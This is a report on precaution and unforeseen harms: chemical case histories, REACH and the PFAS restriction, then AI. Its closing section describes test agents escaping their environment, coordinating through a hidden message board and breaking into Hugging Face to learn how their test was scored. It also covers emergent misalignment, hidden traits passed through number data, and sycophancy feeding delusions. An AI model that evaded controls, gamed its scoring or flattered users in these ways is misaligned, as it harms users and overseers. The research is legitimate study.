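| Harmless chemicals that are persistent | All persistent chemicals | Chance that a persistent chemical is harmful |
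|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 9.2% |
| 30% | 307 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 802 | 1.2% |

The chance for a chemical picked at random is 1 per cent, so persistence is almost useless as a warning in the last row. Yet the ten case histories would be the same in all three rows.

A poor predictor can still justify action if the harm is large enough. In the middle row, restricting every persistent chemical would mean restricting 297 harmless ones to stop ten harmful ones. By the rule that *p* × *H* should exceed *C*, this is worthwhile if restricting a harmful chemical prevents harm worth more than about 31 times the cost of restricting one chemical. A regulator needs to estimate *p*, *H* and *C*, and histories of disasters can help only with *H*, the size of the harm.

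Early warnings raise the same problem. The agency started from each known harm and looked for the first person to warn of it, so it had no reason to look for warnings about products that turned out to be safe. To learn how often warnings prove true, researchers would have to collect the warnings made in a given period before knowing the results, then follow all of them.

The choice of cases can also make ignorance look rarer than it is, because case studies can only cover harms that someone has noticed. If a chemical slightly raised the rate of a common cancer forty years after exposure, doctors might never connect the two.

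However, one case is enough to show that an effect nobody had thought of can cause serious harm, so the sample does not need to be representative. CFCs show that a careful list of known dangers can leave out the worst one.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. To fill this gap, the 2013 volume included Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which examined 88 cases that somebody had called false positives. The work was first published as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

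The researchers searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four publications. To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions:

1. The authorities suspected a risk and took regulatory action against it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

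For each case, the researchers looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and then at individual studies. Their published list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, PCBs |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
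| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk might create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, but their figures don't establish this. The 88 cases are complaints about regulation rather than a sample of regulations, and the agency's false negatives are also a selected group. The difference between 4 false positives and 30 or so false negatives partly reflects how each list was made, and is weak evidence of how often regulators make each kind of mistake.

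The number of false positives also depends heavily on the cases where the evidence is unsettled. Of the 32 cases that the researchers classified as either real risks or false positives, four (one in eight) were false positives. If all the cases classified as "the jury is still out" proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36 out of 88.

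In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but makes the more basic objection that the researchers called some risks real when nobody had shown any harm. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as causes. With such criteria, he argues, they could miss false positives even if there were many.

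This criticism is persuasive, because the researchers set an explicit standard of confidence for calling something harmless but no matching one for calling it a real risk. A government deciding whether to act can sensibly accept a lower standard of proof, but a count made afterwards should treat false alarms and missed risks alike.

Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out excessive regulation of a small but real risk, which critics of precaution complain about too. They list BSE and variant CJD under "the jury is still out", although the agency's 2001 volume presents BSE as a false negative. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and say they published their criteria so that others could repeat the exercise. They remain confident that genuine false positives are rare in the literature they searched.

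The four cases they accepted are still informative. In one of them, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 with a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Until then, a new strain of flu had always led to a major epidemic. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and some died.

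Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong given what officials knew, and hindsight bias is a reason to take their view seriously. Hindsight can make a precaution against a danger that never comes look foolish, just as it can make a missed clue look obvious. The programme also shows that an emergency precaution may have an effect its designers did not expect. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. The committee did not discuss this properly, partly because others thought distribution would then take too long.

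### What the critics get right

R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume for a medical journal, doubted that anyone could find false positives reliably. If a company abandons a drug because it damages genes in a laboratory test, nobody will learn whether it would have harmed patients. Regulators' correct decisions also leave little evidence. Maynard praised the case histories but objected that the editors offered no method for deciding how strong the evidence should be, comparing costs with benefits, or deciding how much harm is acceptable.

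These objections are hard to answer from the cases alone. Gee counts the European ban on growth hormones for cattle as a precautionary action, but Maynard points out that the EU imposed it against the advice of its own scientific committee. The ban was a false positive if the hormones would have done no harm, but whether they would have is much harder to find out once they are banned.

The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary published by Cambridge Network, called the 2013 volume highly political and complained that it counts a false alarm only if regulators act on it. The commentary wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner considered the question of MMR and autism unresolved, but its broader point is fair. Parents refused the MMR vaccine because of a false alarm, even though health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. A count of unnecessary regulations misses this kind of harm.

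The environmental campaigner Nick Meynen, by contrast, thought the agency's conclusions too soft, because separate case histories distract from the economic system that produces the hazards. He also reports that the agency left climate change out of the 2001 volume to avoid controversy. If so, the editors favoured settled cases, which make warnings look more reliable than they would if open disputes were included.

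The best reply to the critics is that the lessons of some of the histories don't depend on a doubtful warning or on how often warnings are right. Asbestos production kept growing for years after experts agreed that the dust was deadly, so even a regulator who worried a great deal about false alarms would have had reason to act. The critics' case is much stronger against general advice to restrict new technologies that show warning signs such as persistence in the environment, because the agency has not shown how many harmless products have the same signs.

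### An argument from scientists' track record

The philosopher Kyle Stanford offers another way to argue that people are probably ignorant of something important, even when no one can say what it is. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their successors accepted, even though the evidence they had supported those theories about as well as the ones they believed.

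Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century biology. Charles Darwin thought that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles which form the corresponding part of the offspring. It seems not to have occurred to him that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, although the evidence he had was compatible with this. The argument goes roughly as follows:

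1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because it does better than all the rivals they have considered.
2. This is a reliable method only if the true theory is probably among those they considered.
3. In the past, it often was not.
4. Today's scientists have no clear advantage in thinking of alternatives, so they have probably missed some too.

Critics mostly attack the last step. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods and instruments have improved, so old failures are a poor guide to present ones. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, during which the most successful theories have hardly changed. Stanford has replied that modern funding and peer review may make scientists less willing to explore unusual ideas. Anjan Chakravartty objects instead that scientists usually keep the best-supported parts of a theory when they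 replace it, and that we can go on believing those parts.

The argument applies fairly well to harms at first. A toxicologist who checks a chemical for cancer, birth defects and nerve damage can call it safe only if that list of harms is complete. Eggshell thinning and the growth of male organs in female snails were not on anyone's list. Devitt could cite toxicologists' newer tests in reply, but many of them check for effects already known from earlier disasters.

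Chakravartty's objection is weaker for harms than for theories. A theory can be mostly right and still miss something, and what doctors knew about asbestosis remained true after Wagner's discovery. But an estimate of total harm can be badly wrong if it leaves out one large harm, even if it gets the others right.

Stanford's argument, which concerns ideas that the available evidence already supported, also fits some of the agency's cases better than others. It fits DDT in food chains by the 1950s reasonably well, but not CFCs in 1930, when even a more imaginative chemist would have lacked the facts needed to foresee the harm.

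The track record for harms is also less complete than the one for scientific theories. Stanford can examine what happened to most of the leading theories in a field. Nobody has done the same for all the chemicals, drugs and machines introduced in a given decade. Any new technology will very likely have some effect its makers did not think of, but most such effects may be trivial or even useful. We cannot estimate from these cases how often one is a disaster.

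## What can protect against an effect nobody has thought of?

Regulators can't test for an effect nobody has thought of, but they can favour technologies that would do less damage if something unexpected went wrong, and they can improve the chances of noticing it early. The European Environment Agency recommends screening out chemicals that last a long time and build up in living things, monitoring health and the environment over decades, and using several technologies for the same purpose instead of relying on one. Screening chemicals this way could have limited the harm from DDT and PCBs, but it would have missed thalidomide, DES and BSE.

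### Why persistence matters when the harm is unknown

Suppose a factory releases 1,000 tonnes of a chemical every year for 30 years, then stops as soon as someone discovers that the chemical is harmful. If half of the chemical breaks down every month, about 120 tonnes are in the environment when the factory stops, and about 30 kilograms are left a year later. If half breaks down every 50 years, about 24,500 tonnes are in the environment when the factory stops, and half of that is left 50 years later. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the harm is.

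*Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* (Persson et al., 2013) sets out three conditions under which a pollutant could become an unforeseen threat to the whole planet. The pollutant disrupts a process that the Earth depends on, nobody discovers the disruption until the problem is global, and the damage is hard to reverse. Chemists can't check a new chemical for an unknown disruption, but they can estimate how far the chemical will spread and how long it will last.

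Novelty, which the European Environment Agency also counts as a warning sign, is much less useful than persistence, because every new product is new.

### The limits in EU law

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, sets numerical thresholds for persistence and bioaccumulation (build-up in living things). *Annex XIII* (2011) defines PBT substances, which are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, and vPvB substances, which are very persistent and very bioaccumulative.

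| | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor in aquatic species | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
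| Evidence of toxicity | Required | Not required |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-lives. For a fish that is 5 per cent fat, a bioconcentration factor of 5,000 corresponds roughly to an octanol-water coefficient of 100,000, well below DDT's. The EU can list a substance that meets the criteria as one that companies may eventually need permission to use, but meeting them does not in itself ban the substance.

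The vPvB (very persistent and very bioaccumulative) category is the closest the law comes to dealing with ignorance, since regulators can list a substance without evidence that it harms anything. Its persistence limit is fairly strict, at a half-life of 60 days in sea water. A chemical at that limit would be 98.5 per cent gone after a year, whereas CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air.

The limits miss chemicals that stay dissolved in water instead of moving into fat, such as MTBE, a petrol additive that polluted groundwater. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has therefore proposed criteria that combine persistence with mobility, which means that a substance does not cling strongly to soil. The agency's *Priorisierte PMT/vPvM-Stoffe in der REACH-Registrierungsdatenbank* (2023) lists 343 registered substances that are either persistent, mobile and toxic, or very persistent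 and very mobile. It found another 474 that are persistent and mobile but have no agreed evidence of toxicity. Restricting all 817 would mean acting without agreed evidence of toxicity on at least 58 per cent of them.

### The eight cases under the same limits

The table below applies the REACH limits to the eight cases, along with a looser test, which a substance meets if it lasts a long time and is likely to spread widely. The judgements are this report's own, not those of the European Environment Agency or EU regulators.

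| Case | Meets the REACH limits? | Long-lasting and likely to spread? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | No | Yes | The limits set no half-life for air, and CFCs hardly build up in fish |
| Asbestos | No | Yes | The annex covers only organic substances and organo-metals, not minerals |
| DDT | Yes | Yes | It lasts for years and is stored in fat |
| PCBs | Yes, for most of them | Yes, once they leak | Makers expected them to stay inside equipment |
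| Thalidomide | No | No | It breaks down quickly in water |
| DES | Probably not | No | Women swallowed it, and the harm depended on timing |
| Tributyltin | Only with tests in mud | Yes, with the same tests | Early studies suggested that it broke down within days |
| BSE | No | Not until someone identified the agent | Nobody knew that the feed was infectious |

DDT is the most encouraging case. Nobody in 1945 could have predicted that it would thin eggshells, but restricting it for its persistence would have reduced that harm too. The annex also covers a substance's breakdown products, which would have included DDE, the compound that thinned the shells.

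However, DDT and PCBs are not an independent test of the limits, because regulators set the limits long after both chemicals had become notorious. Officials in 1929 or 1945 also had no standard tests for the properties the limits cover, although they knew that both chemicals were very stable.

The looser test would have flagged CFCs and asbestos, but it would also have flagged sand. Someone would have needed another reason to worry about asbestos, such as people breathing in its fibres. The useful precaution for thalidomide and DES was to test them on pregnant animals and follow the young into adulthood. For BSE, it was to avoid feeding cattle to cattle.

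### PFAS

A better test is now under way with PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), synthetic chemicals often called "forever chemicals". They contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which the European Commission's *PFAS pollution* describes as among the strongest in organic chemistry. Manufacturers use PFAS in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, food packaging, cosmetics and many industrial products.

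In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed an almost complete ban on more than 10,000 PFAS. Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) explains that REACH restrictions usually cover particular substances. The five countries targeted the whole class partly to stop companies replacing one PFAS with a similar one. They left out a few kinds that degrade fully, because their main concern was persistence.

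The proposal's definition covers any substance with a carbon atom in a fully fluorinated CF₃ or CF₂ group. It includes HFC-134a, the coolant that replaced CFC-12 in cars, but not CFC-11 or CFC-12, because their carbon atoms also carry chlorine.

Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) have assessed the proposal. The risk committee backed a restriction in March 2026 and estimated that a comprehensive one could cut PFAS emissions by about 96 per cent over 30 years. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), the committee supports a ban with exemptions for particular uses and considers 18 months a generally suitable transition period. It did not assess eight sectors in detail, including military uses, explosives and printing, and recommends exempting all uses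 in those sectors until someone assesses them in detail.

The proposal is not law yet. The European Commission is expected to draft the restriction in early 2027, and member states will then vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports heavy lobbying for exemptions. The European pharmaceutical industry's federation has warned that companies will move production abroad unless medicines get clear and lasting exemptions. Amelie Ott of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, wants exemptions only for essential uses that have no alternative, and only for a limited time.

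The strongest practical argument for treating PFAS as a group is that there are too many to assess one at a time. At 100 a year, assessing 10,000 substances would take a century. The day before the socio-economic committee announced its opinion, the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for regulating PFAS too slowly. Rhein-Zeitung's *Chemikalien* (2026) reports that the auditors found most PFAS are unregistered, so the EU has little information about their possible dangers.

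But PFAS are only a partial test of whether governments will act on persistence alone. Researchers have linked some of them to high cholesterol, liver damage and cancer, and contaminated water has caused public anger in Belgium and France. The proposal probably wouldn't have got this far if every known PFAS had seemed harmless. Even with that evidence, the EU will take at least four years to turn the proposal into law. Restricting a chemical that was merely persistent would probably take longer.

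### Monitoring without a hypothesis

Long-term monitoring can reveal effects unrelated to persistence. The Halley Bay records, begun long before anyone suspected CFCs, revealed the ozone hole. The European Environment Agency concludes that research with no particular hazard in mind was valuable, but that the discovery was essentially accidental and so is not reassuring about deliberate monitoring.

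Stored specimens can be even more useful than measurements. A record of ozone levels can show only a change in ozone, but researchers can later examine specimens for things the collectors never considered, as Ratcliffe did with old eggshells and Jensen with museum feathers.

Andrews points out that deciding what to observe is one of the hardest parts of monitoring, and recommends it mainly when someone already suspects a harm. It is also slow and expensive, and small surveys can miss a great deal. If a product harms one person in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case:

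1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

They might not recognise that one case as unusual.

Latency also limits what monitoring can do. Even an excellent health register of asbestos workers, started when the industry began in 1880, would probably not have recorded many mesotheliomas before about 1920. But nearly all asbestos mining took place after 1930, so a discovery in 1920 would still have come early enough to prevent most of the harm.

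Companies can also limit how many people they expose to a new technology while they learn its effects. As Andrews describes, drug companies test a new medicine on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many more, and keep checking after it goes on sale. Testing in stages delays the benefits and works best for harms that appear quickly. Careful follow-up of the first few hundred women to take thalidomide in early pregnancy would probably have exposed the danger within a year. Similar follow-up of women on DES would have missed the harm, because their babies looked healthy.

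### Several technologies instead of one

The European Environment Agency describes using diverse technologies as "insurance" against surprises such as mesothelioma and ozone loss. When one material has a near-monopoly, as asbestos did, a defect in it affects almost everyone who needs that kind of product.

To see what this insurance can and can't do, suppose that five technologies can do the same job, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect. A defect would do 100 units of harm if everyone used the technology, and proportionally less if fewer people did.

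| | One technology | Five with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one defect | 5% | 23% |
| Harm from each defect | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of the full 100 units of harm | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Average harm | 5 | 5 |

Diversity makes bad surprises smaller but more frequent, and in this example the average harm is the same. Diversity reduces the average when harm grows faster than use, for instance because nature can absorb small amounts of a pollutant but not large ones. If harm rose with the square of use, the average in the second column would fall from 5 to 1.

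Alternatives already in production also make it easier to abandon a technology that turns out to be dangerous. When mosquitoes in South Africa became resistant to pyrethroids, the government could go back to DDT. Users of different technologies can also serve as comparison groups. For example, doctors could have compared workers who installed asbestos with workers who installed mineral wool.

Keeping several alternatives in use protects against an unforeseen harm only if they differ in the property that causes it. The European Environment Agency notes that the first replacements for asbestos included other minerals with fibres of similar size, which turned out to carry similar, though much lower, risks. Diversity can also prolong known dangers. Keeping several refrigerants in use in the 1930s, to guard against a danger that nobody could describe, would have left more poisonous gas in people's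 kitchens.

### Unknown benefits and harmless chemicals

Unknown effects can be good as well as bad. When thalidomide went on sale as a sedative, nobody foresaw that doctors would later use it to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The European Environment Agency accepts that too much precaution can deprive society of innovations and lines of research. If unknown benefits are as likely and as large as unknown harms, they cancel out, and ignorance seems to be no reason for caution.

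The best reply is that people can keep a good surprise and stop a bad one if the effect is reversible. Suppose a technology has one unknown effect, equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 over its lifetime. If people discover the effect a tenth of the way through and can stop it, they gain 100 or lose 10, an average gain of 45. If they can't stop it, the average is zero. So even if good and bad surprises are equally likely, it makes sense to try new things that can be withdrawn and to be more careful with those that can't, which supports screening technologies for persistence but not being suspicious of everything new.

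Screening for persistence would still block some harmless and useful substances. Fluoropolymers, the PFAS used in non-stick coatings, are a possible example. Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026) reports that ECHA's risk committee found only limited evidence that they are toxic, mobile or able to build up in living things. But the committee said that regulators have to consider their whole life cycle, because making and disposing of them releases other PFAS. That is a good reason to control factories and waste, but a weaker reason to ban a product if companies can prevent those releases.

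Regulators can make such mistakes less serious by restricting uses instead of whole substances. In 1930 an official worried about persistence could have allowed CFCs in sealed refrigerators, where they replaced poisonous gases, and later refused them in spray cans, which release everything they contain. PCBs show the weakness of this approach, since they leaked from equipment that was supposed to stay closed. Restricting CFCs this way would still have prevented much of their early release, with little loss to anyone.

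Waiting has costs too, because a persistent chemical can be expensive to remove after it has spread. According to Boursorama, the countries that want a PFAS law cite a Commission report's estimate that stopping releases at source would save €110 billion by 2040, while treating polluted water would cost more than €1,000 billion. These countries support the restriction, and the figures do not establish that every use it bans is worth banning.

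### When research makes the cause less certain

More research does not always reduce ignorance. Scientists intensively studied the collapse of bird populations around the North American Great Lakes, and their work kept raising new questions about the possible causes. A Canadian model of how fish species interact also became less predictable as researchers added more biological data.

According to the European Environment Agency, how wider research affects the case for caution depends on where the research starts. Researchers who start with a chemical and look for its effects will find more possible harms as they look more widely, which tends to strengthen the case for caution. Those who start with a harm, such as dying birds, and look for its cause will find more possible causes, which weakens the case against each one. The agency thinks governments may keep restricting a suspected chemical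 until the doubts are resolved, but should stop if research shows that something else was responsible.

This is reasonable but gives little guidance when the doubts are never resolved. More practically, the agency advises deciding in advance what question the research should answer, how long it may take, and whether controls should begin before it ends. Britain's Swann Committee did something like this in 1969, when it recommended limits on antibiotics in animal feed and insisted that calls for more research should not delay them. Its recommendations were influential at first, but officials gave them less weight over the following decades, and researchers did not follow up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

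## Has AI already had effects that nobody expected?

Two effects of AI seem to have surprised almost everyone, and researchers found both in the laboratory. Training a chatbot to write insecure computer code made it praise dictators, and a model came to prefer an animal from lists of numbers. The harms AI has caused outside the laboratory were less surprising. A psychiatrist suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. When OpenAI's software broke into another company's computers in July 2026, researchers had already been discussing AI systems that cheat and evade controls for at least a decade.

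### Chatbots and delusions

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases to report, but he reasoned that a chatbot feels like a real person even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might feed a delusion.

The relevant facts were known by then. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) points out that people with psychosis have worked the latest technology into their delusions for over a century. By 2023, AI researchers had also shown that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. One cause is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer agreement.

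In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later wrote that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had no release test for sycophancy and its other test results looked good. That year, users and their relatives also told journalists about people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, came to believe that they had a divine mission or had made a great scientific discovery.

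OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of crisis in a given week. The last column multiplies those percentages by 800 million, the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed, as cited by the internet ethicist Irina Raicu.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
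|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the estimates are rough. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 per cent in the first row.

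The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Population studies find that roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. At that rate, there would be 200,000 new cases a year among 800 million people even if chatbots had no effect. Unlike the limb defects that thalidomide caused, psychosis is common enough that many chatbot users will develop it by coincidence.

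Clinical research on "AI psychosis" has not yet settled the matter. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on it. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. The chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted at them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger arises when a vulnerable user talks to a chatbot that flatters and makes things up. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of documented cases in which the chatbot may have set off new symptoms, amplified early ones or helped develop a harmful story. These are plausible accounts of how the harm could happen, but they can't show how often it does.

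This was probably in part institutional ignorance. Østergaard's suggestion was in a psychiatric journal, and it is unclear whether anyone who approved ChatGPT's releases had read it. A psychiatrist on the release team might have helped, much as a water chemist might have with MTBE. But OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and chose not to make testing for it a condition of release. It also had users' conversations, so it could look for signs of delusion without waiting for a journal to report them.

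OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard release tests until October 2025. In its automated evaluation of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the latest model behaved as intended 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. These are the company's own scores, but they suggest that it could have found the problem earlier by testing for it.

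### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

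People had long discussed this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It gives the example of a program from a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the course. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued more generally that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference unless their designers prevented it. Probably nobody had predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organise an attack through an improvised message board, but the general danger was already familiar, as with thalidomide's harm to the fetus.

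OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance, which was a case of institutional ignorance within a single company.

The response to a second warning is harder to excuse in this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so they had the information but misjudged it. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hindsight may make the alarm look clearer than it was, but both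 warnings reached people at the company before the attack.

### Insecure code and praise for Hitler

Emergent misalignment is stranger than the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which behaved badly at the task they were given, because bad training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. Jan Betley and his colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Truthful AI, reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

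Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the discovery as an accident. The researchers were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, or how well its aims match human values, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. When they then asked it ordinary questions, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested feeding an unwanted husband muffins containing antifreeze.

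It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how broad the effect was. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments. Models trained on secure code gave normal answers, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself.

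The record of what experts expected is unusually good. Before publication, the team described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. They didn't know the outcome, so hindsight could not distort their answers. However, the survey can't prove that nobody had thought of the effect, because it asked people to judge possibilities suggested to them. The nearest earlier idea was probably the "Waluigi effect", an online theory from 2023 that training a chatbot to behave well makes it easier to bring out an opposite, badly behaved character. The theory did not predict that insecure code would bring out such a character.

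### Attempts to explain it

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice, and found a pattern associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a toxic one.

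Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in an open model before any harmful training. Blocking it during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. But doing so also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and the result comes from one model. Nadaf's code experiments also failed to reproduce the result of Betley's educational control. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

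Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil character. Using the original model's internal representation, they measured how far each test question was from the training examples. After training, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Putting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misaligned answers by about half. In models that had only been told to act evil, harmfulness showed no such relation to distance.

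This is good evidence that the effect follows a pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it in 2024. Li and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and their measure predicts which questions will draw the worst answers from a model trained on harmful examples.

The effect may also be less stable than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues reversed it with only 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the choice of questions and judge, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. These papers raise doubts about the size and permanence of the effect, though several groups have now produced it.

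Researchers knew before 2025 that language models can imitate different kinds of author, which is part of the persona explanation. If that explanation is right, someone might have guessed that training on a malicious programmer's examples would make a model behave maliciously in general. That inference is much easier to make now, though, and the survey suggests that even specialists didn't expect the result.

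### A preference hidden in numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and his colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
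2. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In the strongest result with the model's standard settings, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, even though the word "wolf" did not appear in this training.

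Cloud and his colleagues explained the effect by the models' shared starting point. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why that could matter. Let *θ* be the student's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and let the teacher's weights be *θ* + *t*, where *t* is the small change that produced the trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly *Jt*, where *J* measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step of size *η* that makes the student imitate the teacher then changes the student's weights by

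*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jt*

Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

*t* · *s* = *η* |*Jt*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so at least for small changes, imitation moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the models are writing about. If the two models start from very different weights, *t* is no longer small and the argument fails. The argument also doesn't show that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice the trait.

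Later experiments suggest that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and designs. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work in which ordinary-looking text passed biases between different families of models, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them. The mechanism may be different in that case, since text can carry hints of meaning that numbers can't.

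Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on other conditions too. The wolf preference fell to 12.9 per cent when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. They therefore call it fragile, but they could not check whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models, where Cloud's team had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them.

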